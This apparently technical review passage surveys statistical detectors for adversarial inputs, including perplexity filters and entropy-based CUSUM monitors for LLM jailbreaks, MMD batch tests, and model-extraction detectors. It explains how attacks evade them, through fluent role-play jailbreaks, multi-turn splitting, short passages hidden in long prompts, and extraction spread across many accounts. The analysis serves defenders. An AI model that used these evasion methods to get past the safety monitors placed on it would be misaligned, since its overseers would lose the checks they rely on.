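The choice of reference matters even more for network attacks. *Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification* (Zarkadis and Douligeris, 2026) trained 11 generators on about 170,000 network records with 88 features, covering harmless traffic and 43 types of attack. Four generators passed a first screening, and the table below shows their results on further tests. A p-value below 0.05 means the test found a difference between real and synthetic records. The last column is the probability that a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, correctly ranks a random pair of one real and one synthetic record, so 50% is no better than guessing.

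| Generator | Divergence of attack-type frequencies (Jensen–Shannon) | Averages, p | Covariances, p | MMD, p | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN for tables | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 64% |
| Diffusion model with decision trees | almost 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 65% |
| Small language model | almost 0 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 64% |
| GAN with privacy protection | 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 100% |

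The privacy-protecting GAN does very well in the first three columns of results but poorly in the others. Its divergence is tiny because that column compares how often each type of attack occurs and ignores the other features. The random forest separated its records from real ones perfectly. A classifier trained on its records classified only 3.6% of real records correctly, compared with about 95% for one trained on the output of any of the other three generators.

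Even for the two generators with p-values near 1, the random forest distinguished synthetic records from real ones better than chance, so the MMD test had missed some difference. A generator can also score well by copying its training data. Zarkadis and Douligeris compared the synthetic records with their nearest neighbours in the training set and in a separate test set, and found signs of overfitting in every generator except the one with privacy protection.

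Their reference is a mixture of harmless traffic and known attacks, which suits their aim of producing data for training detectors. Comparing synthetic attacks with it reveals little about whether they could avoid detection. A classifier trained on real records identified the traffic type of the three better generators' records with about 97% precision and recall, so existing detectors would probably recognise a synthetic attack that scores well here. To go unnoticed, an attack has to resemble harmless traffic instead, and one that did would score badly as an imitation of past attacks.

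An attack record also has to be valid, which is a separate requirement from being statistically close. Rahmani and colleagues similarly require dangerous traffic scenarios to be physically plausible and able to happen in reality. For validity, Zarkadis and Douligeris check only that each feature has the right data type and stays between the smallest and largest real values. A record could pass both checks with ten packets, an average packet size of 100 bytes and a total of 1,010 bytes, although the total has to be 1,000. The error is too small for most distance measures to detect, but no real connection could produce that record.

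A consistent row in a table becomes an attack only when someone sends packets that follow the protocol, produce those values and still do the intended damage. A generator that changes the timing of a flood of requests to match ordinary browsing may produce a very realistic record of traffic that is too slow to overload anything. Valid traffic can also be unrealistic. For example, a large backup sent at three in the morning can follow every rule and still be far from anything the network normally carries.

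## Detectors that examine one input at a time

Many security systems flag inputs that are improbable in ordinary operation, so a large backup at three in the morning might well set off an alarm. The designer trains a generative model on real data, and the model assigns each new input x a probability P_ref(x), or a density if the data are continuous. The detector flags x if log P_ref(x) falls below a threshold. This method needs no examples of attacks, which is a great advantage when nobody knows what form the next attack will take.

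Ranking inputs by P(x) alone also loses a lot of detection power. The likelihood ratio test, the best possible detector, ranks them by Q(x)/P(x). The two rankings match only if Q(x) is the same for every input, which would mean that the attacker picks inputs uniformly at random.

The designer sets the threshold using real data that the model did not train on. With 10,000 such inputs, a threshold just above the 100th lowest score gives a false alarm rate of about 1%. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) points out that this works even if the model is poor, because a poor model leads to more misses, not more false alarms. But the false alarm rate can rise without any attack if the real data changes, for example when users start writing in a new language.

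### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks with a 1% false alarm rate. A million inputs contain 100 attacks, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 real inputs, or 9,999. Fewer than 1% of the flagged inputs are attacks, and this would still be true if the detector caught all 100.

For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Setting a threshold that strict requires far more data, because only about one in 10,000 real inputs would score below it.

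An input has to be about 10,000 times as likely under the attack as in real data, a difference of 9.2 nats, before it is as likely as not to be an attack. The attack that makes the classifier with a 1% error rate fail every time provides only 4.6 nats per input, so even a defender who could recognise every error would find that 99% of them were ordinary mistakes.

### Typical data are not the most probable data

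In the braking example, the car ahead brakes hard in 10% of real encounters. The most probable record of 100 encounters contains no hard braking, because gentle driving is more likely in each encounter. Yet only about one record in 38,000 is like this. Most real records contain around ten hard brakings. Any particular record with ten is billions of times less probable than the record with none, but there are so many records with around ten that together they make up nearly all real traffic.

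A generator that never makes the car ahead brake hard would therefore get the best possible score from a detector that flags low probabilities. The generator's KL divergence from real traffic is 10.5 nats over the 100 encounters.

The gap widens as the number of features grows. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a normal distribution over images, centred on a plain grey picture. The grey picture has the highest density, but samples never look like it. With d pixel values, nearly every sample lies about √d standard deviations from the centre, or about 55 for a small colour photograph with 3,072 values. The grey picture's log-density is about 1,500 nats higher than a typical sample's.

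A proposed typicality test flags data whose surprise is too far from the average in either direction. It would catch the grey picture and the traffic without hard braking, but it reduces each input to one number, so foreign data with the usual amount of surprise pass it.

### Foreign images with high scores

Researchers call the general problem out-of-distribution detection, and the foreign data in their experiments usually come from another dataset instead of an attacker. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. The average surprise was 3.46 bits per pixel value for new photographs from CIFAR-10 and only 2.39 for the house numbers, which means the model gave the house numbers much higher probabilities.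 Two other types of generative model did the same. However, a model trained on house numbers gave low probabilities to animals and vehicles.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain this with the same split of the divergence that *PISmith* uses, rearranged:

E_Q[−log P_ref(x)] = D(Q||P_ref) + H(Q).

The left side is the average surprise of the incoming data, and H(Q) is their entropy. House numbers are simple pictures with low entropy, so their average surprise can be small even though their divergence is large. In the 2018 results, a model trained on house numbers had an average surprise of 2.06 bits per value on new ones, so their entropy is at most that much. The divergence from the CIFAR-10 model is therefore at least 0.33 bits per value, or about 700 nats per picture. A detector with access to both distributions would almost never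 make a mistake, but the likelihood score ranks the two collections in the wrong order.

An attacker who repeats one input benefits from the same effect. Suppose there are a million equally common real pictures and the attacker always sends the same one. The divergence is then 13.8 nats and the entropy is zero, whereas for real data the divergence is zero and the entropy is 13.8 nats. The sum is the same in both cases, so every picture gets the same score, and only a test on a batch could detect the repetition.

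Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the explanation by adding faint random noise to the house numbers, which raises their entropy. Detection improved from far worse than guessing to nearly perfect. Entropy may not be the full explanation, though. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that a perfect model of one collection would give zero probability to pictures that never occur in it, so the high scores suggest that the models also fit their data badly.

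Better models would not remove every difficulty, because densities depend on how the data are represented, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. One traffic log might record each car's speed, and another the time it takes to cover a kilometre. The two logs contain the same information, but switching from speed to time multiplies the density at 120 km/h by 16 relative to the density at 30 km/h. As a result, the cars that look least probable in one log may look ordinary in the other.

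Dividing by the density under a second, more general model fixes both problems in principle. The factor of 16 cancels, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the entropy term does too. The result is a likelihood ratio in which the second model replaces the unknown attack, so its performance depends on how closely that model resembles Q. Bomatter and colleagues replaced the second model's score with the size of a compressed image file. This version did fairly well when CIFAR-10 was the real data and house numbers were foreign, but far worse than guessing when the real data were faces.

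Their own method uses a model that turns random noise into pictures by a reversible process. Running the process backwards turns a real photograph into 3,072 numbers that should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The detector checks whether the numbers have the right spread and shape, and whether they show any regular pattern. The scores below are AUROCs, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen foreign picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

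| Real data | Foreign data | Likelihood | Typicality | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| Animals and vehicles | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | Animals and vehicles | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

The noise test is a clear improvement, but it is still weak at telling faces from animals and vehicles. It also performs poorly on genuine photographs with large plain backgrounds, because the model fails to turn those areas into proper noise. The typicality test performs even worse on such photographs. In the first row, the pictures it rated most foreign were genuine CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds.

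AUROC is also a poor guide to performance at a low false alarm rate. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.946 would catch about half of the foreign pictures at a 1% false alarm rate.

Plain likelihood works much better on tables of records, such as sensor readings or network logs, than on images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, compared it with 13 other detectors on 47 datasets, and it had the highest average AUROC, 0.86. They attribute the difference from images to the smaller number of features, usually under 100, and to weaker correlations between them. But the anomalies in these datasets were not designed to escape detection. An outlier filter rejected pGAN's poisoned digits, which were designed to escape detection, less often than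 it rejected genuine ones.

### Perplexity filters

For text, a language model can supply the probabilities, one token at a time. For a prompt of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P_ref(x_t | earlier tokens) ).

A perplexity of 50 means that the model's average uncertainty per token was the same as for a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the average surprise per token. Averaged over an attacker's prompts of length n, it equals the cross-entropy per token, (D(Q||P_ref) + H(Q))/n. Perplexity therefore rises with both the KL divergence from the reference model and the entropy of the attacker's prompts, so, like image scores, it doesn't measure the divergence alone. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) applies the same score to computer system logs, using earlier entries as context, and flags entries with high perplexity.

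Perplexity filters for chatbots became popular in 2023, when the best-known automated attacks added a string of tokens to a harmful request. A search program chose the tokens only for their effect on the chatbot, so they usually read as gibberish. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) cite an early measurement in which nearly 90% of these strings had a perplexity above 1,000. Such strings are close to tokens drawn uniformly at random, the one kind of attack for which low probability is the right test. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) notes that perplexity is the optimal statistic for telling such random tokens from the reference model's text. It reports almost perfect separation between real users' messages and 128 strings produced by a similar search.

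Real users' messages can also have high perplexity. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the perplexity of "This film is good" as 137 under GPT-2, an early language model. Misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045, although the meaning is the same. Replacing "good" with "bad" reverses the meaning but raises the perplexity only to 237. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would block the misspelled sentence.

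*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a filter that caught the search-generated attacks of the time but also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the filter would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every attack. The paper also tested attacks optimised for both harm and low perplexity. Almost all of them passed a filter that checked the whole prompt at once, but only 20% passed one that checked it in sections. Putting more weight on low perplexity made the attacks ineffective, which is another example of the trade-off between strength and realism.

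### Fluent attacks

People were already writing successful attacks in ordinary language. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 of them from more than 40 public sources. The prompts hid harmful requests in role-play, invented characters or hypothetical situations. They sent each prompt to six language models and ran a perplexity detector at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The detector flagged none of them, including the 346 records of successful attacks.

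The 3,000 records contain only 100 different prompts, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. If the prompts were a random sample of attacks of this kind, the result would still rule out a detection rate above about 3%. The prompts' perplexity was at or below the normal range for harmless prompts, so a threshold strict enough to catch them would have blocked most harmless prompts too. The filter's inventors had warned that it does not work on attacks written by people, and Pratap and colleagues attribute the failure more to using the filter in the wrong setting than to its design.

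A better reference model would probably not help much. Even if it assigned every kind of request its true probability, a kind that makes up one message in 10,000 would add only about 9.2 nats of surprise. Over 200 tokens, that is 0.046 nats per token, which raises a perplexity of 20 to about 21. By comparison, the typing mistake in the film review added 2 nats per token.

Attacks on documents can also keep perplexity within the normal range. *Someone Hid It* (2026) measured the perplexity of documents altered to mislead a search system based on language models, and found that the alterations raised it every time. But most of the altered documents still had lower perplexity than the 100 highest-perplexity originals in each collection of roughly 50,000, and none exceeded the highest original. A filter that removed only documents in that top 100 range would therefore miss most of the altered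 ones. A filter with a 1% false alarm rate would remove about 500 originals and might catch more altered documents.

### A short passage in a long prompt

Perplexity depends on the average surprise per token, so a long ordinary prompt can hide a short strange passage. Suppose the first 180 tokens of a prompt average 3 nats of surprise and the last 20 average 7. Those 20 tokens alone have a perplexity of about 1,100, but the whole prompt averages 3.4 nats, which is a perplexity of 30, compared with 20 without the passage. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the same passage would raise the perplexity only from 20 to 22, which is much less than the variation among harmless prompts.

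One remedy is to split the prompt into windows, calculate the average surprise in each and use the highest average. Window length is hard to choose because names and typing mistakes raise the average of a short window, while a long window mixes the strange passage with the ordinary text around it. Using more windows also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of 20 independent windows has a 1% false alarm rate, the rate for the whole prompt is about 18%.

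Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, avoid fixed windows by accumulating evidence along the prompt. At each token they calculate the entropy of the model's prediction for the next one, which is high when many continuations seem plausible. They take the normal level and spread of this entropy from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator places before every user's message. If Z_t is the difference from the normal level at token t, divided by the spread, the detector calculates

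W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t)

and raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. A single jump of 5 adds 5 to W, and the lower values that follow soon cancel it. A shift of only 0.5 that lasts for 40 tokens adds 20. This rule, called CUSUM, dates from the 1950s. One weakness is that ordinary fluctuations also accumulate: if they were independent, the highest value of W would grow with the square root of the prompt's length, so a threshold set on short prompts would give more false alarms on long ones.

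To test the detector, Alshaalan and Rodrigues combined 1,012 prompts from five automated attack methods with 1,012 harmless prompts. They matched the harmless prompts to the perplexity of the more fluent attacks so that perplexity over the whole prompt would not separate the two groups. Its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.51 on six language models. On LLaMA-2-7B, one of the six, the best window method had an AUROC of 0.77 and the entropy detector 0.88. The entropy detector did at least as well as the window methods on five of the models and slightly worse on the other.

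Most of the improvement came from accumulating the evidence rather than from using entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied the same rule to each token's surprisal instead, the AUROC on LLaMA-2-7B rose to 0.92. They kept entropy because the system prompt provides a baseline for it. The token probabilities therefore contained evidence of the attacks, but averaging them over the whole prompt had hidden it.

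They also measured error rates on a smaller set of 724 attacks and almost 800 harmless prompts, and then replaced the harmless prompts with ones of higher perplexity.

| Perplexity of harmless prompts | Entropy detector, false alarms | Entropy detector, attacks caught | 15-token windows, false alarms | 15-token windows, attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the fluent attacks | 29% | 84% | 37% | 82% |
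| Twice as high | 20% | 83% | 49% | 80% |
| Three times as high | 18% | 84% | 99% | 100% |

The false alarm rates are high partly because the thresholds suit a test in which about half the prompts are attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the entropy detector in the first row would raise about 3,500 false alarms for each attack it caught. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

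Base rates also complicate the results on unfamiliar attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold using some of the attack methods and tested the detector on another. The F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell from about 0.8 to between 0.45 and 0.49. Much of that drop could come from a lower proportion of attacks rather than a failure to generalise, because each test used only one attack method, with 100 to 312 attacks, against the full set of harmless prompts. With 200 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, the error rates in the table's first row would give an F1 of 0.51 even if the detector worked just as well as before. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of attacks, hardly changed.

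A detector with this many false alarms can still save money as a first check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used it to decide which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe requests. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of which were attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to LLaMA Guard with almost no change in overall accuracy. About 81% of the prompts flagged in the end were attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the same error rates would produce about 100 false alarms for each attack caught.

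The entropy detector looks for a point where the text changes, such as the start of an added string, but a role-play prompt may have no such point. Pratap and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied the CUSUM rule to whole conversations, scoring each turn for harmfulness and accumulating the scores. The attackers had split each harmful request into four innocent-looking turns. Individually, these turns scored much like harmless ones, so the monitor had almost nothing to accumulate. It flagged 12.1% of the 2,526 conversations in which the attack succeeded and 15.1% of the others. Those others include failed attacks, so 15.1% is not a false alarm rate for ordinary users.

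## Detectors that compare batches of data

A test on a batch can catch an attacker who keeps sending the same genuine picture, which single-input scores miss. It can also reveal a shift too faint to show in one input. Suppose a feature of real images follows a normal distribution, and an attack raises it by half a standard deviation. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best detector for single images catches only 13% of the attacked ones. Averaging the feature over 50 images leaves the shift unchanged but makes the random variation seven times smaller. The detector then catches 97% of attacked batches.

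In this example the defender knows which feature the attack shifts and in which direction. Real defenders rarely know this, so they use a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution without assuming how they might differ.

### How an MMD test works

The defender collects a reference batch of genuine inputs and a suspect batch, say 50 images in each, and records each image's features, the numbers computed by one of the classifier's inner layers. Features work better than raw pixels because two photographs of horses may have hardly any pixels in common. Some detectors also choose the reference images so that the classifier's predicted labels occur in the same proportions in both batches. Otherwise, the detector would flag a user who sent only genuine pictures of horses.

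The test statistic is usually the MMD, which is large when images resemble the rest of their own batch more than they resemble the other batch. Two genuine batches differ a little by chance, so the defender needs to know how large the MMD can get without an attack.

In a permutation test, the defender pools the 100 images, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups of 50 and recalculates the MMD. Doing this 99 times gives 99 values for random groupings. If the suspect batch is genuine, the original grouping is effectively random too, so its MMD is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 values. The defender flags the batch if the original MMD is one of the five largest, which keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% whatever the distribution of the data.

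The test can never flag very small batches at this level. There are only 20 ways to divide six images into two groups of three, and swapping the groups doesn't change the MMD. Even the most extreme division therefore ties with the same division with the groups swapped, so the smallest possible p-value is two in 20, or 10%. With four images in each batch there are 70 divisions, and the smallest possible p-value is two in 70, or 2.9%, which is just low enough to flag a batch.

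### The measured trade-off

*Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) measured how much attack strength an attacker must give up to pass such a test. The main target was ResNet-50, trained to 94% accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The detector was SAMMD, the leading batch detector of the time, which applies an MMD test to features from the classifier's second-to-last layer. With 30, 40 and 50 altered images, SAMMD always caught three standard attacks that try only to change the classifier's answer.

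The paper's own method, the statistical indistinguishability attack, minimises the classifier's loss on the attacker's chosen wrong labels, plus a weight times the MMD between altered and genuine images at each layer. This is the attacker's objective from the strength–divergence frontier with MMD in place of KL divergence, and the weight corresponds to λ.

| Weight on MMD | Images that fool the classifier | Batches of 300 detected | Success rate × chance of escaping detection |
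|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% | 91% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% | 58% |

The last column assumes that a flagged batch does no harm. On that assumption, the middle weight is the best of the three. It lowers attack success by three percentage points and brings detection down to about the rate at which the test flags genuine images, just under 5%. Raising the weight to 128 lowers success by another 39 points with almost no benefit.

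A detection rate of 0.3% is well below the false alarm rate. The altered images probably matched the genuine ones more closely than a second batch of genuine images would have. pGAN's poisoned digits were similarly too typical. A test that also flagged unusually small distances might catch the altered images.

The attack with a 97% success rate was still detectable with more data. Given 1,000 test images, SAMMD detected it 78% of the time, with a 4% false alarm rate. SAMMD needed another 1,000 altered images to tune its similarity function, and the extra tuning data probably helped. Detectors that used a standard similarity function detected the attack at most 27% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 8%. A claim that an attack is undetectable therefore means little without a batch size, though few defenders will have 2,000 altered images from one attack.

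### Other layers and other models

An attack can look realistic at one layer of a network and not at another. When Kaya and colleagues penalised MMD only at the second-to-last layer, SAMMD flagged 1% of batches of 100, but tests on the features of earlier layers, up to the 14th of 17, flagged 80% to 100%. Penalising only the fifth layer cut detection there to 3% but left it at 100% at the 14th. Hiding the attack at one layer could also hide it at similar layers, but only the version that covered every layer cut detection to 3% or less at all of them.

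Matching genuine images one by one isn't enough to evade detectors that compare batches. An older attack makes each altered image resemble one randomly chosen genuine image at a chosen layer. It works well against detectors that score single inputs, but tests on batches of 100 flagged it more than 60% of the time at most layers. Two images that are close at one layer may be far apart at another. The rank correlation between distances at the second layer and distances at the 14th was only 0.16.

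An attacker who works from a substitute model also loses both strength and realism. Kaya and colleagues designed attacks on one network and tested them on another that the attacker had not seen. Even between two ResNet-50 networks, the success rate fell to 46%, and the best layer's detection rate for batches of 100 rose from 3% to 84%. For other pairs of networks, detection was between 89% and 99%. Batches of 50 still escaped detection 40% to 81% of the time, whereas those from a standard attack with a similar success rate almost never did.

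Changing the statistic helped the defender much less than changing the features. With 300 test images, a test that trains a classifier to separate the two batches detected at most 6% of attacks at any layer, compared with 7% for MMD.

Training the classifier on attacked images was more useful. Under the same limit on pixel changes, attacks on this classifier succeeded only 42% of the time, and SAMMD detected 37% of batches of 300. Allowing changes more than twice as large raised the success rate to 82% and detection to 46%. The attacker faced a worse trade-off than against the ordinary classifier, although neither the retrained classifier nor SAMMD would have been a reliable defence by itself.

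### Cleaning a flagged batch

Discarding a flagged batch also discards any genuine inputs in it. *One Stone, Two Birds* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the DDAD paper cited earlier, addresses this problem. It sends each flagged batch through a denoiser, a network trained to undo an attack's changes, before classifying it. Unflagged batches go straight to the classifier. The detector is an MMD test on batches of 100, with a similarity function trained to separate clean images from attacked ones.

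In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report 94.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 67.5% on attacked ones, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Denoising every batch gave 85.1% and 71.8%, so the detector adds about nine points on clean images and loses about four on attacked ones. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, the system scored 78.6% on clean images and 53.9% on attacked ones. The best earlier method that cleans every image scored 70.7% and 42.2%.

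The paper calls the attack adaptive because it has full access to the detector and the denoiser. As printed, however, the attack adds the MMD to the quantity it maximises, which pushes the images towards detection. It would need to subtract the MMD to help the images avoid detection.

On ImageNet, accuracy on attacked images was 53.75% for every MMD threshold tested from 0.010 to 0.025. At 0.030, accuracy fell to 0.46%, apparently because the attacked batches passed as clean. The chosen threshold was 0.020, so an attacker who reduced the MMD by about a third might defeat the defence.

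Zhang and colleagues use their theorem linking error rates to L1 distance to argue that an attack weakens itself by hiding, but their detector measures MMD instead. In Kaya and colleagues' experiment, the attack with a 97% success rate must have had a total variation distance of at least 0.85 from genuine images, assuming the pictures still showed the same objects, yet the MMD test on 300 images barely detected it.

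### Measuring spread and instability

USAD, the detector that caught batches of ten images at 4/255, replaces MMD between features with two other statistics. The first compares how widely the features spread in each batch. The second measures how each image's features vary when Zhou and colleagues add random noise to the image 200 times. Altered images tend to lie near the boundary between two labels, where the features are less stable, so their features vary differently from those of clean images. USAD combines the two statistics, allowing for the correlation between them, and sets its threshold with a permutation test.

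Zhou and colleagues tested the detector against attackers who try to avoid detection. The attack in the table below is designed to fool the classifier while keeping the detector's statistic small. All changes are within 4/255, and the false alarm rate is set at 5%.

| Statistic | Batches of 10, ordinary attack | Batches of 10, adaptive attack | Batches of 50, ordinary attack | Batches of 50, adaptive attack |
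|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | 100% | 19% | 100% | 61% |
| Instability only | 49% | 39% | 100% | 91% |
| Both (USAD) | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

Spread is the better signal for detecting an ordinary attacker, but it is also easier to hide. For comparison, SAMMD caught 29% of ordinary attacks in batches of 10 and 83% in batches of 50.

A second adaptive attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools both the classifier and the detector, evaded USAD more often. USAD flagged only 45% of the attack's batches of 50 images, while a recent single-input detector caught none of the images. Detection at this batch size therefore ranged from 45% to 100%, depending on how the attacker tried to evade it. Zhou and colleagues don't report the attacks' success rates alongside these figures, so it is unclear how much strength the attacker gave up.

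### Stolen language models

Batch tests also suit attacks that need many inputs. In model extraction, an attacker sends a language model thousands of queries and trains a copy on the answers. Each query may be an ordinary question or a sentence from Wikipedia. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tests whether the queries look unusual as a group.

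Their detector collects windows of 1,500 queries and converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then computes the MMD between the window and each of 20 random batches of past genuine queries, and averages the results. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the MMD between pairs of genuine batches, so the designer needs no examples of attacks. The measured false alarm rate was 0.3%, lower than the 5% that this threshold might suggest, probably because an average over 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

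Across 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic, the detector caught every window in which the attacker sent at least 25% of the queries. It caught 94% of windows when the attacker sent 10% of the queries, and 59% when the attacker sent 5%, or 75 out of 1,500.

Liu and colleagues tested adaptive attackers on one of the 14 combinations, the theft of a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. One attacker chose queries with a penalty on MMD, which cut detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70% but also lowered the stolen copy's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. Guessing would get 50%, so the attacker lost about a third of the theft's gain over guessing. A second method of choosing queries did slightly worse on both counts. At shares of 10% or more, the detector caught every window whether or not the attacker tried to hide. Liu and colleagues note that stronger attackers could search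 larger pools of queries or paraphrase them to match normal traffic more closely.

The normal queries and the attacker's queries mostly came from different published datasets, such as film reviews and Wikipedia text. The detector therefore partly measures a difference in subject, and an attacker with access to realistic film reviews might be much harder to catch.

The reference data can also contain attacks. Liu and colleagues mixed attacker queries into the pool of supposedly genuine ones and recalculated the threshold.

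| Attacker queries in the reference pool | False alarms | Windows caught at a 5% share | Windows caught at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

If 5% of the reference data is attacker queries, a window with 5% attacker queries matches the reference and a clean window doesn't, so the detector flags clean traffic and passes the attack. If someone was already stealing the model when the operator collected the reference data, their queries would count as normal.

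### Attacks mixed with normal traffic

The dilution formula from the section on detection limits implies that halving the attacker's share of a batch cuts the divergence to a quarter. Zhou and colleagues derive a matching rule for USAD, which needs about four times as much data to keep the same error rates when the share is halved. They tested mixed batches against an ordinary attack with changes of up to 8/255, using 100 reference images in every test.

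| Attacked share of the batch | Detected, batches of 50 | Detected, batches of 200 | Detected, batches of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

Larger suspect batches help less than expected because the reference set stays small. With n reference images and m suspect ones, the effective sample size is nm/(n + m). It rises only from 33 to 91 as the suspect batch grows from 50 to 1,000, and can never exceed 100. At a 5% share, matching the 65% in the first row would need an effective size of about 133 by the fourfold rule, so the defender would have to collect more reference images.

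If one input in 10,000 is an attack and the attacks arrive at random, most batches of 1,000 contain none, and no batch test will help much. Batch tests can still raise many false alarms. A service that receives a million inputs a day and tests them in batches of 50 at a 5% false alarm rate will flag about 1,000 clean batches daily. With windows of 1,500 queries and the false alarm rate Liu and colleagues measured, the same service would get about two false alarms a day.

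A larger batch also takes longer to fill. The system must either delay its answers until the batch is complete or answer at once and detect the attack afterwards. Delay may be acceptable on a busy service, but not in a car that has to react to a road sign. Late detection is less of a problem with model extraction, because an attacker caught after 1,500 queries may still be far from a useful copy of the model.

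### Innocent drift

Zhou and colleagues measured how often USAD's two statistics flag harmless drift, using CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of clean photographs of the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the spread statistic flagged 9.8% of batches of 50 images and the instability statistic flagged 7.8%.

They then raised the thresholds until only 1% of the newer clean batches set off an alarm. Each statistic still detected more than 99% of batches from an ordinary attack at 4/255. Setting the threshold to allow for a tolerable amount of drift is therefore practical when attacks are much larger than the drift. However, this requires examples of the drift in advance and makes it easier for an adaptive attacker to avoid detection.

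Larger batches make harmless drift easier to detect too. If the feature in the opening example drifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, the detector flags 17% of clean batches of 50 and 94% of clean batches of 1,000. A defender who uses large batches to catch faint attacks has to update the reference data often, and each update could let in an attacker's inputs.

An attacker may also want to hide drift that the operator needs to know about. Kaya and colleagues used pictures with artificial snow, and a batch test flagged every batch of 100. They then altered the snowy pictures to match the features of clear ones, and the test flagged none of the batches, even with 300 images in each. Snow can make a classifier less accurate, so an operator who relied on this test would have had no warning.

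### Grouping inputs by source

The defender also has to decide which inputs belong in the same batch. Testing each account separately makes an attacker's queries a larger share of their batch. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, tests on windows of 100 queries detected nearly every attack when at least half of the queries came from the attacker, but only 5% of attacks when the attacker's share was 10%.

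An attacker can respond by using many accounts. Suppose an extraction needs 3,000 queries. If one account sends them all, they fill two whole windows, and the detector would almost certainly flag both. If 200 accounts send 15 queries each, no account sends enough for a useful test. In a combined stream of a million queries a day, the attack makes up 0.3%, far below the 5% share at which the detector caught 59% of windows. The defender could pool accounts that share a payment card or network address, but only if the attacker has reused one.

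Grouping by account also makes innocent customers look more suspicious. Like a thief's queries, a law firm's differ from average traffic because they come from one source with one purpose. The clean windows in Liu and colleagues' tests were random samples from the same pool as the reference data, so the false alarm rate of 0.3% doesn't apply to customers with narrow interests. Comparing each account with its own history would avoid many of these alarms, but a new account has no history, and a patient attacker can build a history that already contains the attack.
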